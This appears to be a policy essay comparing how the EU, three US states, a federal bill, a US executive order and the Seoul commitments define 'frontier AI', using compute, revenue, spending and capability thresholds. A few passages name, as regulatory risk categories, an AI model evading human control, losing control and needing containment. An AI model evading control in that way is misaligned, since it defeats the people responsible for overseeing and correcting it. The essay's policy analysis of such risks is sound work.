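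Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged the danger of centralization in a short paragraph near the end of their paper. They wanted governments to be able to act against abuses of market dominance and to support wide access to low-risk AI. Elsewhere they suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations meet the cost of a licence. But they protected small developers mainly by keeping the category narrow. A threshold that costs $100 million to reach exempts nearly everyone. Toner and Fist found this "appealing from a competition perspective", although they too warned that powerful incumbents might capture the rules.

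A narrow category exempts small developers from the requirements, but the rules could still affect them because most small companies build on models that someone else has trained. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers should be able to withdraw a model quickly if it proved dangerous, for example by not releasing its weights until doing so seemed safe enough. Under such a rule, an exempt start-up could still lose the free model on which its product depended.

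This explains why so many people who had no plans to train a giant model signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in the autumn of 2023. The statement accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Its more than 1,800 signatories include the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Narayanan. Staff of Meta and Mistral, which release open models, and of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also signed, so there were commercial interests on both sides of the licensing debate.

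No government has since required a licence to train a frontier model, so nobody knows how licensing would have affected the market. The dependence that Howard feared has appeared anyway. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes how Anthropic drew criticism in mid-2026 for a policy that could silently degrade its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, and then reversed it. The episode is good evidence that control over a leading model gives its owner power over rivals, but it doesn't show that regulation was the cause, since Anthropic adopted the policy on its own, without a licensing board.

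Another way to protect small developers is to regulate companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes rules for the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems, partly because criteria such as training compute go out of date. The drawback is that a small company would be exempt even if it built a dangerous model.

### The image in the word

In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the metaphor. They wrote that land grabs and gold rushes in American history had provided "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and feared that AI would repeat the pattern. The metaphor treats a frontier as empty land that belongs to whoever gets there first, which favors companies that train their models on other people's writing. Gina Helfrich's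 *The harms of terminology* (2024) argued for dropping the term "frontier AI" altogether.

The frontier image also has a heroic side. EUI's *Frontier AI power and the public interest* notes that officials behind the initiatives of late 2023 spoke of frontier AI as bringing humankind to a historical turning point. Nerlich compared the phrase to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, since it can suggest pioneering work or a threat to human existence, and thought this made it good at attracting attention. That would be useful to a company that wanted to seem both impressive and responsible.

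The criticism of the word "frontier" has the least evidence behind it of any. The guide *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* offers only a few impressions, such as that the word can sound sympathetic to industry. Still, little would be lost by replacing it, since the G7 used "advanced AI" instead.

### How the companies met binding laws

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test of whether the companies wanted the category as a barrier against competitors. The bill used the category, and because of the $100 million cost condition in its final version, it would have burdened the leading developers and hardly anyone else. Companies that wanted such a barrier should have welcomed it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it in 2024. OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked for licences 15 months earlier, argued that such rules should come from the federal government.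 Anthropic got several of the changes it asked for and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

More money went into the disagreement in 2025. Greg Brockman, who had co-written OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority over powerful AI, became a leading funder of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that a16z also backed. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's bill on frontier models. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed California's second attempt at a law. In Washington, an attempt to stop states from regulating AI at all failed. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), which campaigns for stronger consumer protection, complained that whenever a state considered any AI rule, technology companies made the same arguments that regulation would stifle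 innovation and that self-regulation was enough.

This record fits badly with a joint plan to shut out competitors, since most of the companies fought the narrowest law on offer. It fits better with Stilgoe's complaint about the agenda, because a company can benefit from helping to define a problem, making voluntary promises about it and then opposing the first rule that a court could enforce. The companies may have preferred federal rules in good faith, since dozens of different state laws would be a nuisance. But Congress had passed no such rules, so in practice the preference meant having none.

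A company's lobbyists do not speak for everyone who works there. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories have signed a letter in favour of being able to slow the pace of development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Commentators with no formal role in policy can also have influence. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines this influence by looking at how prominent voices in technology frame AI in political terms.

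In 2023 Howard used the argument about small developers against a proposal that OpenAI staff had helped write. By late 2026 David Sacks was using it against the lower compute threshold that Anthropic wanted.

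## Which definition did lawmakers adopt after 2023?

Since 2023 the European Union and three American states have passed laws on the most advanced general-purpose models, and all four laws include a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26 FLOP, the figure Anderljung and colleagues offered as an example. The EU starts from 10^25 FLOP and allows a comparison with the best existing models. None of the four laws uses danger as the main test for which models it covers.

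| Text | Which models it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act (2024) | The same, with a presumption above 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Foundation models above 10^26 FLOP | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | Foundation models above 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
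| Illinois's SB 315 (July 2026) | Foundation models above 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| US executive order (June 2026) | Models above a secret level of cyber ability | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Foundation models above 10^26 FLOP | A bill in the US House of Representatives |

### The British wording at Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a new set of promises. The text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

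This is the British definition of September 2023 with two small changes. Adding "or systems" extends the definition to the product around a model, such as a chatbot with its tools and filters. Removing "today's" makes it more natural to read the comparison as one that changes as the field advances, although a company still has to guess whether to compare its model when it starts training or when it releases the model. The definition also omits the harmful narrow AI that countries had added at Bletchley.

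The promises apply only to frontier AI. Cohere and IBM signed them, but their models probably trailed the leading ones. If so, the promises, read literally, did not apply to either company until it built a model that caught up.

The companies also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable, and to explain them in a published safety framework. They could base a threshold on a model's abilities, on estimates of risk, or on the safeguards around it. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. A comparison with other models determines whether a company has to check for danger, and the result of that check determines what it does next. This avoids the main difficulty with the July 2023 definition, because people can tell whether the promises apply to a model without first knowing whether it is dangerous.

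Governments made a similar but looser promise. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including the risk of AI helping with biological and chemical weapons.

### The EU's presumption

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit, and it became law in 2024. Their category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Although the name refers to danger, the test is mostly a comparison with other models. A model belongs if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The negotiators may have borrowed this wording from the British, or both may have picked up a phrase already in use.

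*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sets out how a model can enter the category under Article 51:

- Evaluators find that it has high-impact capabilities, using technical tools such as benchmarks.
- The European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission considers seven criteria, which include the model's size, its training data and its number of users.
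- The developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, in which case the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The presumption is rebuttable. As Maldonado explains, a developer can escape it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. This approach was new. In 2023 people had argued about whether to use a numerical threshold or a comparison between models, and the EU used the threshold to decide which developers have to make the comparison. The company has to provide the evidence because it knows its model best.

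GPT-4 is an example of how the two parts work together. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, but by late 2026 OpenAI could easily show that newer models were far more capable. Kimi K3 is a harder case. On the rough calculation that put the American threshold at 330 trillion training tokens, Moonshot would have needed about 33 trillion to pass 10^25 FLOP, only twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The European presumption may therefore cover a model that the American laws probably don't. Moonshot could reply that it had itself ranked Kimi K3 behind two competitors, and the Commission would then have to decide whether the gap was large enough to rebut the presumption.

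The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation as algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. This is close to Anderljung and colleagues' suggestion of a threshold that could fall. Like other relative definitions, the Act's can exclude a model that is still dangerous because better models exist. The Commission might keep such a model in the category because of its impact, for example if it had a great many users, but this would be difficult for a weapons tool with few users.

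The EU returns to danger when it specifies what developers should look for. Maldonado notes that the EU's code of practice narrows systemic risk to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These nearly match the four dangerous abilities listed in the July 2023 white paper.

### Three states and one figure

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes narrow systems. The term "frontier AI" and the threshold both date from 2023, and the threshold comes from Biden's executive order. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law was the first in any state specifically on the safety of frontier AI. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states.

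SB 53 added a new revenue test. Every developer of a model above the threshold has to publish a report on it, but the strictest rules, such as writing and following a public safety framework, apply only to "large" developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anderljung and colleagues had hoped that training compute would roughly track a developer's ability to pay for compliance, and SB 1047 had used the cost of the training run. SB 53 measures the company's income directly, which is a fairer way to decide who can afford to comply. Revenue is a poor guide to risk, though, since a start-up funded by investors can train an enormous model before it sells anything.

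In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models its definition leaves out, including those from smaller companies or "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law. A state department must reassess the definition every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a similar compute threshold, a minimum training cost of $100 million and a clause that covered distilled models. In March 2026, legislators removed the cost condition and the distillation clause and adopted California's language. As computing gets cheaper, a developer might train a model with more than 10^26 operations for $60 million, which the amended law would cover and the original would not. However, the amended law usually excludes small models trained on a large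 model's answers, which the original covered.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which matches California's definition. Its main addition is a requirement for outside audits, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes is absent from the other two laws. By October all three laws had been enacted. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) approved of their emphasis on transparency, arguing that it suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

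A company that operates in all three states therefore has to count its compute only once. But the states' agreement is weak evidence that 10^26 is the right number, because the later legislators copied an earlier text. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for that number.

### What Congress has in front of it

In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It again defined frontier models as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a company also needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. A well-funded laboratory with no customers could therefore have trained a model of any size without taking on the draft's duties for frontier developers.

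On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which grew out of that draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closes this gap by defining a frontier developer as any organization that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Revenue and AI spending affect only how many obligations the developer has. A "large" developer, counting its affiliates, has had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

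The spending test changes which companies face stricter rules. The four companies below are hypothetical, and each has trained a model above the compute threshold.

| Revenue each year | AI spending over three years | Under California's SB 53 | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 billion | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| $100 million | $3 billion | Basic duties | Large |
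| $600 million | $800 million | Large | Basic duties |
| $3 billion | $12 billion | Large | Very large |

All four would have to publish reports on their new frontier models. Large developers would also have to adopt a safety framework and hire an auditor, and very large ones would need ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organization. The second row describes a typical start-up with rich investors, and the third describes an established business that has built one big model. Spending seems a better guide than revenue to which of them is advancing the technology. The first company shows that the bill still takes revenue into account.

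The sponsors defined the danger separately, as "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Help that people could easily find elsewhere does not count, the same point Anderljung and colleagues had made about instructions in a library. Like Biden's order, the definition leaves out disinformation.

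The bill's weakest part is its process for updating the thresholds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only upwards. This limit can conflict with the official's duty to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Suppose, as before, that developers need half as much compute each year for the same performance. At the first two-yearly review, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations would be as capable as one trained with 10^26 when the law passed. That model would fall below the compute threshold whether the Under Secretary raised it or left it alone.

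The same limit applies to the bill's emergency powers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could temporarily stop the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Only models above 10^26 operations are frontier models, so this power would not cover an efficient model below that threshold, however dangerous it was.

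States probably could not fill the gap. The bill would bar them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, made a similar objection to the June draft. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

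The bill is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that in August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to vote on it in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models. In late August, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all': Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on such dangers before the November elections. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the next Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, could produce a federal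 standard.

### A capability threshold that is secret

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 does define its category by what a model can do. It instructed federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (described in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Companies can then choose to let the government examine such a model before its release.

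Officials finished the framework by their August deadline. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and the threshold were classified. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish the framework, so only a select group of companies knows the details.

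Cyber ability was a sensible place to try a capability-based definition, because it is easier to test than a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Keeping the threshold secret may also stop developers from tuning their models to score just below it. But a company outside the group cannot tell whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the threshold evenly. That is tolerable while the scheme is voluntary, but a government could hardly fine a company for exceeding a threshold it was not allowed to see.

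### Britain still has no law

British officials wrote the definition of frontier AI that the Seoul signatories used, but the British government has not put any definition of the term into law. The Labour Party won power in 2024 after promising binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative programme, but no bill followed.

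On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out Britain's plan to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

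The compact's four subjects all cover what companies and governments should do. Countries that want to check whether anyone is doing it will also have to agree on which models the compact covers. At Bletchley they agreed on a sentence loose enough for everyone to accept, but agreement would be harder if the compact required anything specific.

### Replacing the number

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to drop the fixed threshold because, she argues, it covers harmless models and misses capable ones. She proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, consult the private sector, write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and update it regularly.

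She is right about both problems, but her solution combines two definitions that can conflict. She wants the category to stay small and follow "today's technological frontier", and she praises the EU for comparing models with the most advanced ones. She also wants the category to include the models that pose the greatest risks. An old but dangerous model would fit only the second definition, so the agency would have to choose which to prioritize.

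A definition written by an agency would also be easier to challenge in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an agency can update a regulation more quickly than Congress can amend a law, and usually has more expertise, but a law passed by Congress has more democratic legitimacy and is better protected from legal challenges. American courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, as they did under the *Chevron* doctrine. An instruction to identify "capabilities relevant to the risks" would give a company's lawyers much more to argue about than an instruction to change a number. The institute suggests that Congress write a broad definition and let an agency fill in the technical details, which would at least make clear that Congress meant the agency to do so.

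Others would regulate companies instead of models. For the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) made the case for this approach and suggested spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Many of the new laws' requirements already concern the whole company, such as those on governance and security against theft. A company's budget is also easier to check than the abilities of a model it has not built yet.

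The FRONTIER Act partly bases coverage on AI spending. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, praised it for focusing on "the handful of companies" at the top and tying coverage to their investment in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the spending test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold, and the safety framework has to cover only a developer's frontier models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold. Even if one bigger model made the company count as very large, its framework could legally omit the models below the threshold.

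A rule based only on spending would cover all of them, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model, one of the two cases California's legislators had warned about. A scope clause could catch both by covering any model from a company that spends enough and any model that tests show to be dangerous. No legislature has passed that combination. The EU comes nearest, since its Commission can include a model that used too little compute for the presumption.
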